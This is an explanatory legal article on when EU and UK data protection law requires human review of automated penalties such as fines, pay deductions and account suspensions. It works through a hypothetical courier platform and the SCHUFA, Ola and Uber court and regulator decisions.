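# Human review of automated penalties: when the law requires it and whether it works

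## What an automated penalty is and where a person can enter the process

An automated penalty is a disadvantage that an organisation imposes on a person for supposed misconduct or poor performance, using software to select the person, the penalty or both. For example, a delivery platform lowers a courier's score, an employer sends an attendance warning, a road authority issues a fine from a camera image, or an online service suspends an account. In human review, a person examines such a case and can change the result. European law sometimes requires this review before the penalty takes effect, sometimes only afterwards and on request, and sometimes not at all. Most of these requirements come from two EU regulations, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act.

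Organisations automate penalties because software can process large volumes quickly and apply the same criteria to everyone. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists both benefits in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making). It also warns that an error, such as out-of-date data, can quickly affect large numbers of people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that predefined rules can automate a decision without any artificial intelligence.

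In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber EUR 824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts by itself, temporarily on suspicion of fraud or after low customer ratings, and permanently when the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while deactivated. Complaints from 171 French drivers started the case, according to the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's national authorities, in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final ruling as of October 2026. The company calls the fine disproportionate and says people now take part in these decisions and drivers can challenge them, as Biçer (2026) reported in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment,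 account suspensions*.

### The steps of a penalty

A hypothetical courier delivers meals through a platform whose software gives each courier a reliability score. Three late deliveries lower this courier's score from 92 to 78. Couriers who fall below 80 lose first choice of shifts, and the software suspends the accounts of those who fall below 70. This courier now chooses shifts after the others, and the busy evening hours may already be taken.

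*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press explainer, describes the core of such a process in three steps. Data go into a model, the model produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. For a penalty, the notice and the appeal follow. A person can enter at any of these steps.

| Step | The courier (invented) | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The app records three deliveries as late | Check the records, correct a wrong time, add what the app did not capture |
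| Rule or model | A formula converts deliveries into points | Decide what counts as lateness and how heavily it weighs; test the formula before use |
| Score or flag | The score falls from 92 to 78 | Find out why the score moved and whether the reason fits this courier |
| Threshold | 78 lies below the line of 80 | Set the line; send cases close to it to a colleague |
| Penalty | The courier loses first choice of shifts | Approve, soften or stop the penalty before it takes effect |
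| Notice | The app informs the courier | Give the reasons in plain words and name someone to contact |
| Appeal | The courier disputes one late delivery | Hear the courier, weigh new evidence, reverse the penalty |

One record can make a big difference. If each late delivery lowers the score by the same amount, that amount is about 4.7 points. Removing one of the three would bring the score to about 82.7, and the courier would have first choice of shifts. Two more late deliveries would lower it to about 68.7, and the account would be suspended.

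Suppose one of the three deliveries was late because the restaurant handed over the meal twenty minutes late. The recorded time is correct, so a check of the data finds no error. The person who wrote the formula could have prevented the problem by excluding waiting time at restaurants. A reviewer who examines the case before the penalty could notice the delay, but only if the app also logged when the courier arrived at the restaurant. The courier knows about the delay without any log, but has no chance to mention it until someone asks or an appeal opens.

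Simpler penalties go through the same steps. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, another part of the ICO's draft guidance, describes a clocking-in system that flags an employee who has been late a defined number of times. The system counts late arrivals without calculating a score, and it does nothing after raising the flag. The personnel manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as a decision with meaningful human involvement. If the system had sent the warning itself when the count reached the limit, no person would have taken the decision, even though the data and the threshold would have been the same.

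A speed-camera fine can be issued without anyone checking the image or the letter. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body replaced by the European Data Protection Board in 2018, used this example in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). A fine based purely on camera evidence is an automated decision, but it does not necessarily involve profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. The fine becomes a decision based on profiling if the authority monitors someone's driving over time and sets the amount according to earlier offences. The courier's score involves profiling from the start because it evaluates the courier.

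An officer can check a plain speeding fine with the photograph, the number plate and the speed limit at that spot, but a dispatcher checking why a score fell from 92 to 78 needs to know which deliveries the formula counted and how it weighed them. The ICO warns that profiling is often complex, and that reviewers may find its results hard to explain or challenge.

### Designing the rule, reviewing the case, hearing the appeal

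The ICO does not count designing a system or typing in its data as meaningful human involvement. An organisation defending an automated penalty may point to the people who built the system, since they decided that couriers should lose points for lateness and set the thresholds at 80 and 70. Those choices affect every courier on the platform, but none of the people who made them has looked at this courier's week. They did their work long before there was a decision about a particular person to influence.

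In simple cases, however, the ICO regards the decision as the human's own. For example, if a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts and the system accepts or rejects cards accordingly, the system has evaluated nobody. A platform would have trouble describing its threshold of 80 this way, because a courier reaches that threshold through an evaluation of past conduct.

In prior review, a person reviews each case before the penalty takes effect. On the platform, a dispatcher would look at the three deliveries while the courier still had first choice of shifts. The EDPS considers oversight at this stage potentially the most consequential, because an operator can intervene before the output does any harm. Under a matching condition in the ICO's draft for UK law, the reviewer must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and while the reviewer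 can still change it. Being involved in time is not enough if the reviewer only rubber-stamps the output, that is, approves it without examining whether it is right.

Review on request happens after the penalty has taken effect, and only if the person penalised asks for it. It takes less staff time, since only disputed cases reach a reviewer, and it can bring in facts that no log contains. Under the ICO's earlier guidance, *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?*, the reviewer should consider the original facts and any further evidence the person supplies. Our courier could explain about the restaurant. But the courier can't recover shifts that others took in the meantime, and a courier who never complains, perhaps for fear of seeming difficult, gets no review.

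A decision can still count as automated if the person affected can appeal it. The ICO gives the example of a bank that uses software to decide whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. A member of staff looks at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. In the ICO's view, that decision lacks meaningful human involvement.

Audits of finished cases are another form of control, and they belong with design because they can lead to changes in the rule itself. An auditor who finds that the formula penalises couriers for slow restaurants can have it changed for everyone, but a courier whose case was not in the sample stays penalised unless somebody goes back to it. Case-by-case review is a poor remedy for a bad rule. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS treats a frequent need for human intervention as a sign of deficient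 design and advises organisations not to put such a system into production until they have dealt with the risks.

### The GDPR and the AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to people whose personal data are processed and places duties on the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Personal data are any information about an identifiable person, such as a courier's delivery times, an employee's clocking-in record or a photographed number plate. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Where police or prosecutors punish criminal offences, a 2016 EU directive applies instead, and some speeding fines will fall under it. The directive prohibits such decisions unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least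 a right to human intervention.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both AI systems as products and their use. It places duties on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it. The duties are heaviest for high-risk systems, which are those with uses the Act lists as high-risk. Human oversight is one of the central requirements for these systems, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in a commentary on the EDPS checklist.

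The GDPR and the AI Act overlap, but complying with one does not establish compliance with the other. A clocking-in system that counts late arrivals against a fixed limit processes personal data, so the GDPR applies to it, but it may not count as AI under the AI Act. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in the means of oversight before the system has penalised anyone. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight, which leaves organisations to work out much of what makes a reviewer effective.

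The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and in February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Rijo explains that these articles permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data. The ICO revised its guidance to match in March 2026 and put the new version out for consultation, so the examples in it show how a regulator reasons but do not settle EU law.

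Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces Article 22 to the French data protection law of 1978, which followed a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link all the data it held on each citizen through a single identifier. The French legislators had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decision-makers would evade responsibility by deferring to computers. Their law covered decisions that involved assessing human conduct, as penalties usually do. It barred courts from basing such decisions on an automated profile at all, and barred public authorities and private bodies from using one as the sole basis. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the rule to every member state, with exceptions, and listed performance at work, reliability and conduct among the things a machine might evaluate.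 The chapter *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* quotes the European Commission as writing, while that directive was in preparation, that "human judgement must have its place". Authorities scarcely enforced the rule in those years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank (FPF, 2022). During the drafting of the GDPR, the European Parliament proposed to cover profiling-based decisions that rested "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The final text, which has applied since May 2018, kept only "solely", and much of the argument about human review concerns that word.

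### The questions to answer, in order

For the first part of the analysis the ICO suggests three questions: whether the system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated. It advises considering them together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision will probably look for human involvement in the wrong place. If the platform thinks of its decision as the choice of 80 as the line, it will find a manager who took it. If the decision is to deprive this courier of first choice of shifts, there may be nobody. Someone who has to approve a penalty process, or judge an existing one, can work through these questions:

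1. What exactly is the decision about this person, and does it have a legal or similarly significant effect?
2. Did a person with the power to change the outcome examine the case before the penalty took effect?
3. If nobody did, does an exception in the law allow the penalty without prior review, and what safeguards come with it?
4. Is the software a high-risk system under the AI Act, and who then has to oversee it?
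5. If the penalty concerns work, does a newer employment or platform law reserve the decision for a person?
6. Where the law leaves a choice, do the likely errors and their cost justify prior review, or is review on request enough?
7. Can the reviewers recognise a wrong penalty, and has anyone tested whether they do?
8. What does the person penalised learn about the reasons, and who hears the appeal?

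## Deciding whether a penalty counts as a decision with legal or similar effect

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", that "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the article applies only if three conditions are met together: the case involves a decision, that decision rests on automated processing alone, and its effect on the person is legal or similarly significant. A penalty that fails any of these conditions falls outside Article 22, but the rest of the GDPR still applies to it. For example, a courier can ask for a copy of the recorded delivery times and have a wrong one corrected.

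Whether a decision is solely automated depends on what people did in the case. The other two conditions concern the penalty itself, so an organisation can check them before assigning reviewers.

### What counts as a decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, relying on recital 71. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which help to interpret its articles but impose no duties of their own.) Under that recital, a decision "may include a measure", and the examples given are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The ICO's draft guidance for the United Kingdom also treats the term broadly, as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does next or engage a person's rights.

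A penalty doesn't need a formal letter to count as a decision. A deduction from pay or a blocked login can qualify, and so can a score that a company only calculates and passes on, as in a case involving a German credit agency.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. Its score estimates the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan, by placing them in a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group has. A woman the judgment calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade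 secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision, or whether only the lender's refusal could be one.

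The Wiesbaden court was worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but only from the organisation that takes it. If the lender alone took the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ. The lender would have to explain it but could not, because a lender generally does not know how the agency arrived at the number. The Court of Justice shared this concern and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 if the law treated the score as merely preparatory. None of the article's safeguards would then apply to the score, even though it decided the outcome in practice.

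In its judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court found the concept of a decision wide enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, so the Court took the condition on automation as met. For the condition on effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding of fact that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score is insufficient. The score thus plays "a determining role" and affects the person at least significantly. The Court concluded that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person scored.

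The words "draws strongly" come from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the Court of Justice neither defined them nor set a percentage. The only indication of a threshold is the phrase "almost all cases". A lender that refuses half of its low-scoring applicants after reading their payslips may or may not be drawing strongly on the score.

The Court also held in this judgment that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which can be breached even if nobody invokes it individually. The phrase "right not to be subject to" could otherwise be read as requiring the person to object first. The Article 29 Working Party had already taken the Court's view in its guidelines, in a passage that Zwenne (2022) quotes in *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG*. An organisation therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) to apply from the first case onwards, even if nobody complains.

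### When the penalty comes later or from another organisation

Suppose the courier's platform passes the score of 78 to a second delivery company, which turned away 97 of the last 100 applicants with scores below 80. (The figures are invented.) This is close to the SCHUFA case, because the score comes from profiling and practically determines whether the courier gets a contract. The platform would need an exception for calculating the score, even if its own app had imposed no penalty. It would also have to explain the score to the courier, since the second company doesn't know about the three late deliveries. The argument would be much weaker if the second company had turned away only 40 of the 100, after interviews and reference checks. A platform should therefore find out how recipients use scores before sharing any with them.

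The position is less certain inside a single organisation. The Court stressed that the SCHUFA case involved three parties, and its ruling expressly mentions a third party. If the platform both produces the score and imposes the penalty, the courier can challenge the penalty and get the explanation from the same company, so most of the gap disappears. Part of it remains if a person formally imposes the penalty. For example, a manager might receive a monthly list of couriers scoring below 70 and almost always end their contracts. The platform could argue that the manager took the decision and the score only prepared it, but SCHUFA lost with that argument. The Court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many companies are involved, so it would be prudent to treat the score in such a process as a decision too.

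A score reduction may affect a courier only after later reductions are added to it. Three late deliveries lowered the courier's score from 92 to 87.3, then to 82.7 and then to 78. The first two changed nothing for the courier, but after the third the courier lost first choice of shifts. That loss resulted from all three records, so a reviewer who opens only the third will miss the fact that the restaurant caused the first delay. Reductions that have no immediate effect may still need a review later, and the platform has to keep the evidence on them until then.

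### The Ola rulings on deductions and fraud scores

Three drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola asked it for their data, partly to show how closely its software managed them, which would help prove that they were employees. They also asked for the logic behind its automated decisions, so in March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had to examine Ola's systems one by one and determine which made decisions that Article 22 covers.

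One Ola system decided that certain rides were invalid and then imposed a penalty or deduction on the driver. Ola's explanation showed that no person intervened beforehand, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of 'Ride Hailing apps' and their drivers* (2021). The court held that these deductions met the test because they affected the drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) places this holding at paragraph 4.51 and reports that the court classed the effect as similarly significant. The reasoning would also support finding a legal effect, since it starts from contractual rights, but Article 22 requires only a legal effect or a similarly significant one. Ola had to tell the drivers the main assessment criteria and their role in the decisions, so that the drivers could check whether the deductions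 were correct and lawful.

The drivers were less successful with the earnings profile, the system that detected irregularities and the system that assigned trips. These had some influence on how drivers behaved, but the court found that the drivers had not proved a legal or similarly significant effect, as Gellert and colleagues explain. Because these claims failed for lack of proof, a driver in a later case who can show weekly earnings before and after a change in the profile would be in a stronger position.

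Ola also calculated a fraud probability score, which predicted how reliable a driver was. The district court treated this as profiling and ordered Ola to disclose the personal data behind the score, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the ruling. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further on 4 April 2023. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on that day's three rulings against Uber and Ola, the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions within Article 22 but still granted most of what the drivers had asked for, including an explanation of fraud probability scores. The court therefore regarded calculating such a score as an Article 22 decision. A press report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre confirms this and lists assigning rides and rating drivers among the other decisions that met the test across the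 cases.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court in the Ola appeal found that the company had wrongly refused the drivers' requests and that its information must be complete enough for a driver to understand or challenge the decision. Neither that summary nor Metikoš's commentary mentions the deductions. Anyone relying on the 2021 finding about them should first check the appeal judgment (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:804).

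These Dutch court rulings are not binding in other countries. On scores, however, the appeal rulings are consistent with the SCHUFA judgment, which followed eight months later.

### Whether applying a simple rule is a decision

Suppose an employer deducts EUR 10 from an employee's pay whenever they clock in more than ten minutes late. A manager chose the ten-minute limit and the amount. The software compares the clock-in time with the scheduled start and subtracts the money.

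On one reading of the ICO's draft, this software takes no decision. The draft requires the system to evaluate or analyse personal data in some way, so merely "applying a rule that a human has already set", as in the payment-card example, is not enough. But the draft also lists "issuing a penalty, fine, or charge" among the decisions that have a legal effect. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a fine may have a legal effect even if the software decided nothing. On that reading, though, the simplest automated fines would fall outside the law, whatever their effect on the person. By contrast, the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines count a purely camera-based speeding fine as an automated decision.

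The narrow reading has some support in recital 71, which describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. The Court of Justice repeated this language in the SCHUFA judgment when it explained the purpose of Article 22. Applying a rule about ten minutes involves very little evaluation of a person.

The wording of Article 22 favours the broad reading, because the article covers automated processing "including profiling". If every decision had to contain an evaluation of the person, every decision would involve profiling and the word "including" would be pointless. Zwenne notes that Article 40 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR exempts certain automated decisions from Article 22 if they do not rest on profiling and are necessary for a task in the public interest. The Dutch legislature would hardly have needed that exemption if such decisions had been outside Article 22 from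 the start. The published accounts of the Ola deductions also support the broad reading, since they mention the absence of a person and the effect on the contract but not the complexity of the rule.

Taken together, the EU texts support treating the EUR 10 deduction as a decision, but none of the sources is conclusive. A national statute cannot settle the meaning of an EU regulation, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the SCHUFA case concerned profiling, so the Court of Justice did not have to rule on a simple count or limit.

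The narrow reading would also let a platform avoid Article 22 by replacing its reliability score with a cruder rule, such as suspension after five late deliveries. Like the score, that rule would not account for delays caused by slow restaurants, but couriers would have fewer rights against it.

In the United Kingdom, an employer could cite the ICO's draft guidance to defend the deduction, but this would be risky. The software matches a clocking record to a named employee, compares it with their start time and takes money from their pay, which is arguably an analysis of personal information. The card example is different because the type of card doesn't show how its holder has behaved. The final guidance may also differ from the draft, or a court may disagree with it.

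### Grading six penalties by their effect

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or duties. Zwenne's examples include ending a contract, refusing a benefit and imposing a traffic fine. To judge whether an effect is similarly significant, the ICO suggests looking at how much the decision affects things such as a person's finances, employment, housing, health, education, reputation or access to essential services. The grades below assume that no person took part before the penalty took effect. Courts or regulators have dealt directly with fines, deductions and account suspensions. The other grades are inferences from the same texts.

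| Penalty | Legal effect | Similarly significant effect | Covered by Article 22(1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score drop with no consequence | No | No | No |
| Loss of first choice of shifts | Only if the contract promises that choice | Probably, if earnings fall noticeably | Probably |
| First written warning | Usually not | Usually not | Probably not |
| Warning that counts towards dismissal | Possibly | Probably | Probably |
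| Fine or deduction from pay | Yes | Depends on the amount | Yes |
| Suspended account | Yes, if it ends the contract | Yes, if it stops the person's income | Yes, except perhaps a very short block |

**Score drop with no consequence.** A fall from 92 to 87 that changes neither shifts nor pay leaves the courier's position unchanged, but other consequences are hard to rule out. The fraud team may sort its cases by score, or customers may see the number and choose someone else. The ICO names automated scores that influence trust ratings or professional standing as a possible significant effect on reputation. Before relying on this grade, the organisation should list every system and person that uses the score, and if there are none, it might reconsider whether to calculate the score.

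**Loss of first choice of shifts.** The effect depends largely on how much pay the courier loses. Suppose a courier earned EUR 500 a week, EUR 240 of it in the busy evening hours, and now earns EUR 150 in quieter hours instead of that EUR 240. The loss is EUR 90 a week, or 18 per cent. No text sets a percentage, but a loss of this size that lasts for weeks is hard to call minor. In a comparable example, the ICO says that setting a factory worker's pay for each shift by an algorithm's predictions about productivity can have significant effects. The Amsterdam District Court was not persuaded in 2021 that trip assignment affected drivers enough, but according to the press account, the appeal court found in 2023 that assigning rides met the test. Some contracts promise priority to couriers with a certain record. Removing that priority would change a contractual right, so the reasoning on Ola's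 deductions would apply even if the loss were small.

**First written warning.** A warning about three late arrivals is unpleasant, but it is not as serious as a legal change if nobody counts it later and it doesn't affect pay or hours. The ICO's example of an attendance warning does not help here because it is about the personnel manager's involvement, not whether the warning is significant. The answer may change if the warning goes on a file that managers consult for promotions, or if a future employer will see it.

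**Warning that counts towards dismissal.** An employer's procedure may allow dismissal after the third warning within a year. The first and second warnings then have a lasting effect, because each brings the employee a step closer to dismissal. If the employer can dismiss only after giving these warnings, each of them arguably also changes the employee's legal position. The SCHUFA reasoning supports treating them as decisions with legal or similar effect where managers dismiss nearly everyone who reaches the third warning, since the count then determines the result. Having a person review only the last warning would make little sense if software issued the first two and nobody checked them.

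A fine creates a debt, and a deduction takes away pay that the person had earned under a contract, so both have legal effects. Article 22 sets no minimum amount for legal effects, so a deduction of EUR 10 qualifies as well as one of EUR 500. An organisation could argue that the word "similarly" implies that legal effects must be significant too. That reading is possible, but relying on it is risky when a process issues thousands of small fines. Fines for criminal offences fall under the 2016 directive instead.

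**Suspended account.** The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that deactivating Uber drivers had both a legal and a similar effect, since Uber had ended their contracts and they could no longer work through the app, as the law firm BDK Advokati reports in *Uber judgment*. Temporary blocks are more contentious. In a 2021 passage quoted by Zwenne, the district court considered a block after a fraud signal too short to count, because Uber lifted it as soon as the driver contacted a member of staff. By contrast, the Dutch regulator's fine against Uber, now under appeal, also covers temporary deactivations, and the ICO says that an automatic freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision. A company that wants to rely on the 2021 ruling should be able to show how long its blocks last in practice, because a block that ends after a ten-minute call may be minor, but a driver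 who waits four days for a reply loses four days of income.

The same penalty can affect two people very differently. One courier may deliver on Saturdays for pocket money while another relies on evening shifts to pay the rent, and the platform usually does not know who depends on the work. The ICO advises organisations that process data at scale to apply the safeguards to every decision of a given type, unless they are confident they can accurately identify the people it significantly affects. For the platform, this means judging the loss of shifts by its effect on a courier who depends on them.

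## Deciding whether a person was involved enough in law

Article 22 of the GDPR covers effects such as a suspended account or a deduction from pay, but it restricts a decision only if it is "based solely on automated processing". A decision made without anyone seeing the case plainly meets that condition. Cases in which someone took part, such as a dispatcher who clicked "approve" or a manager who signed a list, are harder because the GDPR does not define how much that person has to do. Regulators and courts have developed a test that depends more on the person's work on the individual case than on their job title or the written procedure.

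### The test in the EU guidelines

The main EU text on this point is the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines (WP251). According to Rijo, the Working Party revised them in February 2018 and the European Data Protection Board endorsed them that May.

Under the guidelines, a decision is not solely automated if the software in effect only makes a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes account of other factors in making the final decision. On the delivery platform, the software might propose suspending a courier whose score has fallen to 68. If a dispatcher reads the delivery records, notices that a restaurant handed over one meal late and considers whether a suspension is fair, the decision is not solely automated, even if the suspension goes ahead.

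An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's profiles to people but has no actual influence on the result, the decision remains solely automated. The Working Party requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data.

A reviewer can have influence without changing every result. A dispatcher who examines a correct penalty and approves it has done the job, but the database will show the same approval if the dispatcher never opened the file. A dispatcher who approved all 200 suspensions last month may have worked with very accurate software or may have approved its output without checking it, so the organisation needs other evidence of what the dispatcher examined. The Working Party advises organisations to record how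 much humans are involved, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment (the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing).

In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority consulted on a draft account of meaningful intervention. It argued that assessors must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). On that view, giving a dispatcher every permission in the system would arguably not be enough if the dispatcher let an obviously wrong suspension through.

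### The five criteria in the UK draft

The United Kingdom has put the test into its statute. A decision there is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO lists five criteria for such involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
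- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

In the ICO's example of an attendance warning, a personnel manager reviews the clocking-in data before issuing the warning, and this makes the manager involved enough in law. The ICO does not describe the manager's work in more detail, so the table adds invented details to show what would probably satisfy each criterion and what probably would not.

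| Criterion | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The manager opens the case before the warning goes out | The manager receives a copy after the employee does |
| Influence | If the manager cancels the warning, the system sends nothing | The manager can add a comment, but the system sends the warning anyway |
| Authority | The manager may excuse lateness caused by a rail strike | The manager must issue a warning whenever the count is right |
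| Training | The manager knows that the clock sometimes assigns employees to the wrong shift | The manager believes that every flag proves lateness |
| Relevant data | The manager reads the clocking times, the rota and the approved absences | The manager sees a name and the word "late" |

Some employers will object to the row on authority because they want the same discipline for everyone and tell managers to issue a warning whenever the count is correct. A manager under that instruction can still correct a wrong clocking time, which is a real check on the facts. But the manager cannot consider the rail strike, because the employer has already chosen the penalty for every employee. The ICO sets no minimum amount of discretion, so such an employer should at least let managers depart from the rule for a stated reason.

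None of the five criteria mentions time, but a reviewer needs time to take the relevant data into account. Suppose a dispatcher receives 240 proposed suspensions in an eight-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each. If reading a courier's delivery records takes five minutes, the dispatcher can read them in at most 96 cases, and the platform cannot credibly claim that a person considered the data in all 240.

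The ICO expects the reviewer to apply the criteria to every decision about a person. It considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient because they leave some decisions unchecked. If an employer issues 400 warnings a month and a manager examines 20 of them before they go out, the other 380 have no meaningful human involvement.

The ICO's condition that human involvement come before the penalty is a problem for processes that suspend first and review later. If software suspends a courier on Friday evening and a dispatcher opens the case on Monday morning, the courier loses a weekend's income through a decision that no person made. The dispatcher's decision on Monday about whether to end the contract may be a human one, but the weekend's suspension is still solely automated. The platform could have someone on duty on Friday evening, or delay the suspension until the dispatcher has seen the case.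 If it has to block accounts at once, for example to stop a fraud in progress, it needs a legal basis for doing so without prior review.

The points about spot checks and timing follow from the test in the Working Party's guidelines, though the guidelines don't state them explicitly. A reviewer can't have influenced a suspension they never saw, or one that had already taken effect before they reviewed it.

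The ICO advises organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved. A log that shows only the manager's name and the time of approval is weak evidence of real involvement. A short note such as "checked rota, two of the five late arrivals fell on approved medical appointments, warning cancelled" shows which data the manager considered and that the manager could change the outcome. In a case decided by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, the company could not show this.

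### The Uber judgment of April 2023

Four drivers sued Uber after it permanently deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud and ended their agreements. Uber told the court that people had made these decisions. According to BDK Advokati, Uber had told driver 3 what behaviour led to the deactivation. Its messages to drivers 1, 2 and 4 contained no specific details.

Uber said that software called ERAF first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of the company's operational risk team then took the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. As described, this process resembles the Working Party's example of a person who receives a recommendation and considers other factors.

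The court nevertheless held that the decisions about drivers 1, 2 and 4 were based solely on automated processing. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or otherwise let them give their side. The court reached the opposite conclusion about driver 3. Uber had stated, without being contradicted, that it interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and the court found that this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

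The court considered the human reviews "only a symbolic act", according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. According to BDK Advokati, Uber lost because it could not show what the two employees had done, so the court did not necessarily find that they had done nothing. A company that carried out a thorough review could still lose if it kept no record of it.

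The protocols were of little help because they described what employees were supposed to do in every case. Uber needed evidence about each of the three drivers, such as a note of which trips an employee had examined and why the driver's behaviour looked like fraud rather than a mistake. Cases in which the same team had rejected the software's fraud flags would also have helped, by showing that staff could and did overrule it.

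It is less clear whether a company must always speak to the person before imposing a penalty. BDK Advokati concludes that people need a real opportunity to express their view before the decision. But the court's reasoning, as the firm reports it, also fits a narrower reading, in which the interview mattered because it showed that someone had looked at the case. On that reading, detailed notes might have been enough without an interview. An interview is still safer for a severe penalty, and it can bring in facts that the records lack. A scripted call after the company has decided would be much weaker evidence of human involvement than the conversation with driver 3.

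The court also held that Uber had wrongly refused to give drivers 1, 2 and 4 information about the automated decisions. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay drivers EUR 584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with a disclosure order, plus EUR 4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

### The Uber fine of August 2026

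The Dutch authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022. The authority made the decision on 17 August 2026, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), and announced it on 21 August. According to the EDPB, the authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 and Article 13, which requires organisations to inform people when they collect their data. Uber has since stopped the conduct.

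The French data protection authority, the CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. According to the CNIL's short account, *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority treated both the temporary and the permanent deactivations as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human being should have looked at these decisions first.

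Sterling reports that Uber suspended some drivers for fraud after its systems concluded that they had taken unnecessary detours to inflate fares, or had accepted trips without intending to complete them. A route record can show a detour, but the reason may be a closed road or a passenger's request. The driver's intention is even harder to infer from a cancelled trip. An employee who looked at the map or called the driver could have cleared up some of these cases before the driver lost any income.

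Uber disputes part of these findings. It told Sterling that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate the suspended accounts without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. Uber said it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations based on ratings in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

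Uber's defence on fraud does not address the finding about temporary suspensions. If a person reviewed the account only before a permanent deactivation, the temporary suspension still stopped the driver's income automatically. Uber could argue instead that a brief suspension has no significant effect, as the Amsterdam District Court accepted in 2021 for one kind of block. Uber and the authority disagree about the facts of permanent deactivations for low ratings. If Uber proves on appeal that employees took part, the judges will have to examine what those employees did, as the Court of Appeal did in 2023.

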